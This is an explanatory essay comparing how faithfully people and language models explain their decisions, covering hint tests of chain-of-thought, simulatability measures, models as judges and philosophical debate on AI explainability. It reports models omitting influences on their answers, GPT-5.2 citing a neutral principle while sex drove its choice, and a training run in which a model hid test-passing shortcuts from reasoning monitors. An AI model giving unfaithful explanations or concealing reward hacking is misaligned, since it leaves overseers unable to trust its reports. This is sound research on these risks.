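Experts also disagree about whether likelihood ratios are the right goal. Morrison and colleagues consider the alternatives logically untenable. Two experts at NIST have warned that the method can let personal preference into testimony, especially since another person may assess the same evidence differently. This concern applies most where examiners estimate the ratio by judgment. When Martire and colleagues asked handwriting examiners how common certain features were, the examiners' estimates were off by an average of 20 percentage points. Even a juror who understood a ratio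 based on such estimates would be relying on the examiner's error.

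## Language models given the same tests

Researchers have adapted several of these experiments for language models. People and models worked from the same materials only in studies of mock appeals, which compared their decisions, not their explanations. Tests of models' explanations follow the logic of the human experiments but use different cases and scoring methods, so a model's score is rarely directly comparable to a doctor's. The newest models with published scores on these tests, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for the models in use in December 2026.

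### Reporting hidden preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the comparison of stated and estimated weights for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Their co-author Adam Morris had led the study of people choosing homes and films.

A language model could describe sensible preferences about homes without any information about its own decisions, because its training text is full of people discussing what they want in a home. Plunkett and colleagues therefore gave the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on five attributes. A computer drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The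 character took whichever option had the higher weighted total, calculated as in the study of homes.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices for the characters and estimated the weights from those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. Next, the researchers told each model to imagine making another choice of this kind and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The models did this in separate sessions with no earlier choices in view, so they could not infer the weights from their own behaviour.

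| Correlation of stated and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hidden preferences, stated weights from models without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Hidden preferences, after practice at self-description | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row, which shows the untrained models' guesses, is the control. In Nisbett and Wilson's study of the job applicant, people who had never seen the file guessed its effects on readers' judgments about as accurately as the readers reported them. Here, the untrained models' guesses were almost worthless, so the trained models' reports cannot have come from common sense. They may still not have come from introspection, because training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have given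 it a tendency to describe Macbeth as liking low ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the reports came from introspection or from this side effect of training.

To give the models practice, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Practice also helped with ordinary preferences, which the researchers had not instilled, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would like. But the control does not cover this result. A model's ordinary preferences are probably close to common sense, so it could score well by guessing.

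Plunkett and colleagues compare the models' scores after practice with the 0.80 that people reached when choosing homes, and conclude that models can report their weights about as accurately as humans. The models scored higher after practice than the GPs (0.66) and the people choosing films (0.57). But none of the people had practised describing themselves, and before practice the models scored below all three groups. The people had also just made their choices and could remember some of them.

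The correlations also differ in how much they depend on getting the direction of each weight right. When weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that gets every direction right but reports the same size for every weight would score about 0.87. If it got only four in five directions right, it would score about 0.5. The models' first scores could therefore mean that they usually reported correctly what Macbeth liked and disliked but gave little information about how much. People choosing homes probably gained less from getting directions right, since almost everyone prefers a better kitchen. The GPs' average also fell when Harries removed direction from their scores.

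These models could apparently describe some of what drove their choices, and practice seems to have made them better at it. It is still unknown whether they do this as well as people, because no one has given both the same choices and scored their descriptions in the same way.

### Models as judges

Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal in which the general's character swayed US federal judges and precedent had no detectable effect. Like the law students, the model was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy for the general.

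This comparison is fairly direct. A federal judge and the law professor Nancy Rapoport, who reviewed the study, note that the model and the judges received the same packet, which contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. But the judges were 31 different people, while many runs of GPT-4o are more like one judge with no memory deciding the same case repeatedly. A pattern in those runs may therefore not hold for other models.

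Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, by telling it to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another language model drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

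Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A driver had injured his passenger, and the court had to decide which of two states' laws applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges often did not.

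Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a flexible standard gives judges some discretion, so a "wrong" answer may be a reasoned choice. The case also tests the models on what they do best, a technical question with a textbook answer. Klerman and Spamann had found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges in this case, so its lack of effect on the models does not distinguish them from the judges here.

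Both studies tested what changed the decisions, but not whether the models' stated reasons were faithful. The closest they come to such a test is GPT-4o's remark that sympathy was irrelevant, because changing the general's character did not change its decisions. On this one point, its explanation matched its decisions, whereas the judges' opinions did not match theirs. But GPT-4o's might match for the same reason that a stockbroker can describe his decisions by reciting what his profession taught him. If a model decides and explains by the textbook, its decisions and explanations will agree whether or not the explanations report how it decided.

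In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said that models write plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He gave this as one of three obstacles to replacing judges with AI, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He also described a gap between how human judges make their decisions and how they justify them, and said that models learn mainly from the justifications.

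A model may also respond to things that neither experiment varied. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about legal interpretation could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. No lawyer would accept the format as a reason, so a model trained on legal opinions is unlikely to give it as one, just as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

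Research on models as judges still mostly examines their decisions rather than the reasons they give. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares about 50,000 decisions by laypeople, legal professionals and three models in six experiments on cases where a legal rule conflicts with justice. It would take little extra work to collect the models' reasons as well and check them against the facts that changed their answers.

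### Hints that go unmentioned

The usual test of a language model's explanation checks whether it mentions what influenced the model's answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher looks for any mention of it in the explanation. The explanation is usually the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

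In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that two models usually didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Models of that generation sometimes gave unfaithful explanations even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that when models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, some systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The paper suggests, on preliminary evidence, that these models lean towards "yes" or "no" and build the argument to fit. The rate reached 13% in one model, but was only 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length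 before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfectly faithful on this test, although it looks very unfaithful on the test with planted hints.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint has no influence to disclose. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged in 2025 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

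The test also detects only one kind of fault, omitting a hint that influenced the answer. The GPs' main error was claiming to have used cues that hardly affected their prescriptions, and this test would not have caught it. A model would also pass if it attributed its answer to ten considerations when only two determined it, as long as the hint was among the ten.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests fail to distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an incomplete one. A model's answer comes from an enormous number of calculations across its network. Its written reasoning has to compress these into a few paragraphs, so it will leave something out, and sometimes that will be the hint.

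On questions that take several steps to answer, many explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Models with a larger reasoning budget also mentioned hints far more often on these questions, up to 90% of the time in some settings. And a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it. For example, a hint that points to C might lead the model to write an argument for C and then answer C. The argument produced the answer, but it doesn't tell the reader why the model argued for C.

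Zaman and Srivastava argue that written reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful because it omits a hint, though they do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Intuitive judgments of a transcript are not an adequate substitute, so they recommend using several measures together.

Their last piece of evidence may also apply to the judges in the war-crimes appeal. If a judge's dislike of the general made the precedent against him seem more convincing, and the precedent then decided the judge's vote, the judge's written opinion gives the last step correctly but omits the one before it. Anyone who accepts this defence of a model's explanation should also accept it for a judge's.

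Limited budgets explain the judges' omissions much less well than the models'. Models often mentioned the hint when they had more room to do so. The judges had 55 minutes, and a second hour is very unlikely to have led one to write that she had read the statute more strictly because the defendant was rude. The most likely reasons for her silence are that she was unaware of the influence or that professional norms kept her from putting it in an opinion, though nobody has tested these explanations.

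The defence also does little to help the person who receives the explanation. Vuković would have the same grounds for complaint whether a philosopher called the opinion unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Researchers can at least find out more about a model than about a judge, because they can ask the model the same question with and without the hint and see whether that particular answer changes. A judge who has read about one general cannot decide the case afresh with the other general in it.

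### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a doctor says she didn't prescribe a drug because the patient had weak kidneys, a colleague should be able to predict that she would prescribe it to a similar patient with healthy kidneys.

In one example, a model reads a short description of a patient, including age, sex, type of chest pain, cholesterol and blood pressure. It decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. It then gives the opposite answer for a second patient who differs only in age. Age must have mattered, so a faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it.

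To turn this into a measure, the researchers use another model as a predictor. It sees the first patient, the first model's answer, and the description of the second patient, and predicts the answer for the second patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the explanations removed 7 of the 25 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 28%. A score of 100% would mean that the predictor was always right when given explanations, and a negative score would mean that explanations made its predictions less accurate.

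Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Both cases in each pair came from real data or an existing set of moral dilemmas, and they differed in no more than two features. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which gave NSGs of 11% to 37%.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, whoever wrote it, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Predictors did slightly worse with the replacements. A model's own explanations had an advantage of between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG, even over those of stronger models. Morris and colleagues had used outside observers for the same purpose and also found an advantage for self-description. The sizes of the two advantages cannot be compared because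 the scales are so different, but both suggest that the explainers had some information about the decision that an outsider lacked.

The explanations sometimes misled predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one such case, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 responded similarly. Of the study's results, this is the closest to the war-crimes appeal, because the models gave a neutral principle as their reason when a personal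 characteristic was behind the decision.

It was not typical, however. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most misleading about the influence of education and occupation, and no worse than average about sex, race and age. The models seem mostly to have had trouble describing how they used relevant information. The GPs' errors were similar, since the cues they overrated were legitimate medical ones.

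Models' explanations helped far more on diabetes (an average NSG of 43%) than on moral dilemmas (6%). Some of the shortfall comes from randomness, as with the fingerprint examiners who changed their minds about borderline prints. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation can make it fully predictable. But for the two models that the researchers examined, knowing the model's usual answer to every question would have given NSGs of 78% and 91%, while the explanations reached only about 35%.

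There is no matching figure for people. Harries came closest when she predicted the GPs' ratings from their stated weights, but she did not measure how much a doctor's explanation improved someone's predictions of that doctor's decisions. The test would work on people with little change. One GP could read a colleague's reasons for prescribing to one patient, then predict the colleague's decision about the next.

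Prediction is also a limited standard for judging explanations. NSG is an average, so a model can score well and still give a badly misleading explanation in an important case. The tests gave the models no obvious incentive to hide anything. The predictors were other language models, which may get more or less from an explanation than a patient would.

Researchers can also use prediction by asking a model to carry out the counterfactual test on itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models classify a text, such as a film review, then change as little of it as possible to flip their own answer. They fed the edited text back in to check whether the answer flipped. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. However, the ten models were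 from older families, and Mayne and colleagues found that size stopped making a clear difference once models were moderately capable.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the key evidence before making its edit. The edits then overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they were less faithful explanations because they flipped the model's answer less often.

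### When training punishes what a model writes

A much larger distortion can come from training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

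Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng's (2026) *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that over the run, the model used words connected with shortcuts 61% less often, but its solutions showed 26% more signs of them. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs of shortcuts are a fair count of the shortcuts themselves, then there were roughly 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the written reasoning for suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

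This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a similar run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That makes it hard to attribute the drop in mentions under the penalty to compression, which is how Zaman and Srivastava explain many of the hints that models leave out.

Chinese judges work under a similar rule. They cannot cite ordinary precedents in what they write, but they can still read them and find them persuasive. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the precedent seemed to affect the judges who left it out as much as those who mentioned it. American judges may mention a defendant's insults, but a judge who gave them as her reason for reading a statute strictly could expect an appeals court to reverse her. In each case, penalizing judges for stating a reason may not reduce its influence on their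 decisions.

The evidence is stronger for the model than for judges, because Google could compare the start of training with the end, and one training run with another. Nobody has studied the same judges before and after they learned which reasons are acceptable. The law students are the nearest substitute. Their decisions were more in line with the kind of reasons lawyers give than the judges' decisions were, but students differ from judges in many other ways.

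The omissions may also have different causes in people and models. A judge can knowingly leave out a reason she expects others to reject. The penalty only had to make the model less likely to write some sentences than others, which can happen without anything like an intention to conceal.

Google gives the result as an example of why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues' practice sessions suggest the alternative of rewarding a model for describing its decisions correctly, whatever the description contains. That requires knowing the correct description in advance. Researchers can know it for a model if they give the model specific preferences, such as Macbeth's preferences about ceilings, but a court doesn't have this information about its judges.

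## Whether AI should be held to a higher standard than people

Courts routinely rely on judges' reasons, even though nobody can check them as closely as Google could check its model's. Some philosophers therefore think it is unfair to demand more of AI than of people. The dispute depends partly on psychology, because both sides make claims about how well people know and follow their own reasons.

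### The argument against a double standard

In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of AI. It wanted regulators in fields such as law, medicine and finance to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those systems were less accurate.

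Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, see a double standard in demands like this. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but object to the kind of explanation that critics want. Their argument has four premises:

- People explain their decisions by citing reasons. They do not describe the mental processes behind the decisions, and they are often wrong about them.
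- We accept such explanations as good enough, even from judges.
- AI systems can give explanations of the same kind.
- How much transparency we demand should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

They conclude that we should not require an account of an AI system's inner workings where we would accept reasons from a person.

The idea of levels of explanation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose Mary stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explains her decision well, and a list of her brain states would not improve it. A judge's reasons for a sentence are longer but of the same type. An insurer's software could also produce explanations at this level, for example that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night.

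This argument is convincing about how much detail an explanation needs, but much less convincing about whether the explanation has to be faithful. A bank that blames an applicant's income when her recent move lowered her score is giving a reason rather than a mechanism, but the reason is false. People's failure to explain themselves faithfully is grounds for being wary of their explanations, but it doesn't excuse unfaithful explanations from a machine. These failures are also less general than the argument suggests. People choosing between homes described the weights they had used quite accurately, and GPs did so moderately well.

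### What the public demands

It is not clear that the public applies a double standard. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) showed Americans real bail cases from Broward County, Florida, and varied whether a human judge or an AI program had handled them. Each participant read eight cases and rated statements about the judge or program from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

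In one experiment, with 194 participants, a judge or a program made the decision. Participants wanted a justification from each about equally, with a difference of 0.02 points. In the other, with 200 participants, the judge or program only advised another judge, and participants wanted a justification slightly more from the human adviser, by 0.17 points. In both experiments, participants agreed more strongly that the decision maker or adviser should give a justification than with any statement about its authority, skill or blame.

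The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. Lima and colleagues also did not ask what a justification should contain or how much accuracy people would give up to get one.

In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, however, people demanded less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Both results could be right. People may expect justifications from both judges and programs, but want to know about the inner workings only of programs, because they assume they already know how judges think.

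### A faulty sensor and a formula about dogs

In 2022, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended holding AI to a higher standard than people. They argue that a system's reasons are not always enough to explain what it did. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. The aircraft's software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This explanation is correct but omits the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which is what engineers most needed to know about.

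Crash investigators ask similar questions about people, however. If a pilot had made the error, they would want to know about his training and how long he had slept, though neither would be among his reasons for lowering the nose. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations matter for people too, but they reply that we can often give them for software, whereas we understand the brain too poorly to do the same for a person. People also design the software and can change it, which makes them more responsible for what it does. If decisions should be as transparent as we can reasonably make them, we should ask for more transparency from whichever decision maker is easier to inspect.

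They also doubt that every AI system can give reasons of the human kind. A program that recognises dogs in photographs might rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. A second program could describe it roughly in words, but Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we could not verify whether the description was faithful.

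This objection applies even to language models, which give their reasons in ordinary words. Those reasons can be wrong, as GPT-5.2's were when it explained its choice in the self-driving car dilemma. But Günther and Kasirzadeh are too pessimistic about verification, since the researchers caught this error by swapping the men and women in the dilemma, without looking inside the model.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

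Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may already be as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. People's hidden thought processes evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone, and are fairly safe, while AI systems change quickly and have very different data and goals. Some researchers fear that an AI system could follow its instructions disastrously, for example by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision maker would do. Hill also worries that AI will invent forms of discrimination that nobody knows to look for.

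Driving software has made some mistakes of this unfamiliar kind. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) mentions Tesla software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. In *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) describe a 2016 crash in which a Tesla apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky. Human drivers cause many crashes, but not by mistaking vehicles for the sky.

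Hill probably overstates how uniform people are. GPs disagreed about whether smoking counted for or against treatment, and one fingerprint examiner made far more false exclusions than colleagues. Still, hospitals and courts have long experience with the kinds of mistakes people make.

The argument also supports testing more clearly than explanation. Buijsman notes that people generally discover mistakes like the one about the moon through extensive testing. If the car had displayed the message "I slowed down for an orange light", the message would have correctly stated why it slowed, but the driver would still have had to look up to see what was wrong.

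### Whether people act on the reasons they give

Another philosopher, Uwe Peters, disputed the premise that people are as opaque as machines. In a 2022 article, he argued that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to reject similar applicants, and will criticise her if she doesn't. She therefore tends to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave, even if it wasn't why she rejected the first applicant.

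Peters contrasts a person who explains her own judgment with two programs, one that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and another that explains the predictions. Suppose the first relies on ethnicity, but the second gives age as the reason because age correlates with ethnicity. The explanation has no effect on the predictions, so it will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a person who cited age might then start to rely on it. Peters also worries that people will trust an AI system's reasons because they assume it is committing itself to them as a person would.

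His best evidence comes from later versions of the experiment in which people defended a choice they had not made. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people received false feedback about their own views on a policy, and many still held the altered view a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it.

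These experiments show that people stick to their choices, but not that they follow the reasons they gave for them. A man who defended the wrong photograph by praising the woman's dark hair may choose her again, but that does not show that dark hair now matters more to him.

Research on how people weigh information gives Peters less support. In the experiment on poisonous bugs, having to justify 20 judgments did not change how people made the others. The Plymouth GPs' stated weights matched their later ratings (a correlation of 0.46) no better than their original ratings (about 0.51), so there is no sign that their judgments had moved towards those weights. This is a rough test, because the second task was different and the later figure covers only 19 of the GPs.

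Peters could answer that nobody held the doctors to their statements. He expects commitment to work best where other people check for consistency, and gives medicine and the courts as examples. But he also treats the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as evidence that people usually follow their stated reasons. This inference is weak, because a patient who sees only one prescription could not have noticed that her doctor overstated the influence of family history.

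The courts are a better example for Peters, because judges publish their reasons and lawyers quote them in later cases. But a judge can follow her stated reading of one law and still let her dislike of a defendant affect how she reads the next. Peters also accepts that a commitment cannot change the past. If the recruiter rejected the applicant for her accent, becoming stricter about experience does not help that applicant.

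The contrast with AI is also weaker for language models than for the two programs in his example. A model that writes its reasoning before answering can be influenced by what it has written. A company could also save a model's stated reason and instruct the model to apply it in future cases. Without an arrangement like this, a reason given in one conversation does not constrain the model in the next.

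### Accuracy instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that demanding explanations from medical AI can lead to deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. London considers it "a lethal prejudice" to always prefer a transparent system over an opaque one that detects disease more accurately.

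London discusses a well-known case in which a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The network's developers chose a less accurate but more transparent model so they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, but that using it to decide who needs intensive care would be a mistake because nobody had tested it for that purpose. He wants regulators to approve each system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, as they approve drugs for particular conditions.

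The network would have scored well on a test of how accurately it predicted deaths, so someone had to look inside a model, or know a good deal about hospitals, to realise that asthma was a problem.

The aspirin and lithium examples also concern a different kind of explanation from the one NIST asks for. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still truthfully say that she prescribed it because of the patient's mood swings and the results of trials. London's stronger point is that doctors often adjust treatment for age or other illnesses using judgment they cannot fully put into words. The comparison with an opaque system is fair here, and usually nobody has measured how accurate the doctors' adjustments are.

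Buijsman replies to London that a more accurate system does not necessarily produce more accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without help. A group that also saw the answers of an 86% accurate system was right only 53.9% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

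These results show that hospitals should test doctors and software together, which London also recommends. They do not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations of AI usually fall short. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues, however, that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Buijsman also cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so explainability may require giving up less accuracy than London fears.

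Accuracy serves some purposes of explanation better than others. A patient who knows the risks, the alternatives and how often the system is right has much of what she needs to consent. But a system that accurately predicts survival may recommend a treatment she would refuse because of its side effects, so she also needs to know what it was designed to achieve.

A system's overall accuracy is of little use to someone appealing one of its decisions. Reed and colleagues give the example of a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient. Even careful doctors get some diagnoses wrong, so a court asks what information the doctor considered and how she reasoned from it. If a hospital answers that its software is right 95% of the time, the patient still doesn't know whether her misdiagnosis was unavoidable or happened because the software failed to use her blood test.

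*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends interpretability against the charge of lethal prejudice. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical AI. Buijsman similarly would allow an opaque system to support a decision as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output.

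This proposal depends on the person's explanation being faithful. A doctor might accept the software's answer and then find medical grounds for it, as the German physicians who saw a program's estimate could have done. She would formally meet Buijsman's condition, but the patient would be given a human rationalisation of an opaque decision.

### What each can do, in 2017 and now

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared the explanations that people and AI systems could give. Several entries in their comparison need revising, mainly because language models can now talk about their decisions.

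| Assessment in 2017 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| People can explain a decision afterwards without having prepared to | Still true, but language models can do it too |
| People's explanations may be inaccurate | Depends on the task: people described their choices of homes well and their choices of films less well |
| People feel social pressure | Still true: Chinese judges seldom cited a precedent that seemed to sway them and that they were not allowed to cite |
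| AI decisions are reproducible | Only partly true of language models, which can answer the same question differently |
| AI feels no social pressure | Misleading: a remark about a professor's opinion can change a model's answer, and a training penalty made a model disclose fewer of its shortcuts |
| AI explanations need engineering, a list of relevant terms and stored records in advance | Language models can discuss factors that nobody listed, but checking what they say still requires records |

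Language models have therefore gained the human ability to explain anything on request, along with the human risk that the explanation is false.

The advantage that has lasted best is that researchers can test an AI system's explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple rule that should predict what the system does in similar cases. Let f(x) be the system's decision about applicant x, and let e(x) be the decision that the rule predicts. The explanation is faithful for this applicant if

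e(x′) = f(x′)

for every x′ that differs only slightly from x. If a bank says it refused her because her income was below €30,000, the rule predicts that the software will accept her at €31,000, and anyone with access to the software can check. A regulator could then require explanations to pass such tests in a certain share of cases, instead of demanding perfection.

Testing whether a sensitive characteristic influenced a decision matters more for AI than for people. If a loan officer never learns an applicant's race, we usually assume race did not affect the decision. Software can work out characteristics such as age, sex or social status from other information, such as shopping data, so deleting them from the file does not guarantee that they had no influence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that companies may need to collect this sensitive information to check that their software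 isn't using it.

"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" (2017) recommended holding AI to a similar standard of explanation to people for the time being. This would stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by handing decisions to software, without requiring a manufacturer to explain why its toaster classified the bread as ready. The paper expected the question to be revisited as the burden of providing explanations became clearer.

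### Cross-examination, repeated errors and reruns

A lawyer can cross-examine an expert, a higher court can reverse a judge, and a regulator can strike off a doctor, but nobody can fine or disgrace software. Zerilli and colleagues don't think this difference justifies a higher standard for AI. They argue that we threaten people with punishment because people have motives to behave badly, and that machines don't need the threat because they have no such motives. But the companies that build and buy the software do. If an unreliable system saves a bank money, the bank can be as tempted to use it as a loan officer is to be careless, so sanctions need to apply to the bank.

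Safeguards such as appeals and cross-examination also work less well on people than they appear to. Zerilli and colleagues note that appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was truthful, and that many appeals need the court's permission. The FBI's hair examiners gave invalid testimony for decades even though lawyers could cross-examine them. Cross-examination works poorly when the witness sincerely believes a false explanation and the lawyer has nothing to compare it with.

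A single AI system can also repeat its error in every case it handles. An applicant whom one loan officer dislikes can try another bank, but this will not help if both banks use the same software. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions, such as a supreme court's, also affect many people, and that we should demand more transparency wherever more is at stake. This is a good reply in principle, but it does not exempt the software. If a bank replaces 200 loan officers with one system, far more depends on how that system decides than on how any one officer did, so by their own principle it deserves closer scrutiny.

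Human errors can spread too, as the hair examiners' did through shared habits and training. Correcting the examiners' errors meant reviewing hundreds of trials. Once engineers find an error in software, they can correct it everywhere at once, though the people already harmed will still need a remedy.

Engineers can also inspect every calculation behind an AI system's decision. Buijsman explains that this often helps less than expected because there are too many calculations to survey, and a single one rarely means anything to a person. Someone who wants to know why she was refused usually learns more if the system is run again on an altered version of her file.

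The best reason to hold AI to a higher standard than people is that its explanations are easier to test. When a loan officer says that an applicant's recent move made no difference to his decision, his bank has little way to check. If the bank's software refuses her, the bank can put her old address back in the file, run the software several times and see whether the decision changes. This takes little effort, so a regulator has no good reason to accept the bank's word instead.

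## Using human explanations to build a benchmark

A regulator that tests AI explanations still has to decide what result is good enough. Researchers have used human explanations to set that standard in three ways. Human explanations can serve as an answer key, which measures how closely the AI's reasons resemble a person's. They can also be scored to give the AI a score to equal or beat, though the comparison is only as informative as the scale used. Finally, they can supply criteria for judging whether the AI mentions what experts think should matter. An AI system could do well on all three and still give a false account of how it reached its decisions.

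### Human reasons as the answer key

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared a model's reasons with lawyers' reasons. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation in a case. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.77. They used two methods to identify the passages behind each prediction. MaRC searches for short passages that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several simpler methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

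Two removal tests measured faithfulness. *Sufficiency* is high if the model stays confident when it reads only the chosen passages. *Comprehensiveness* is high if it loses confidence when it reads everything except those passages. Both compare the result with a blank page. In the usual case, where the model is most confident with the full text, the formulas reduce to

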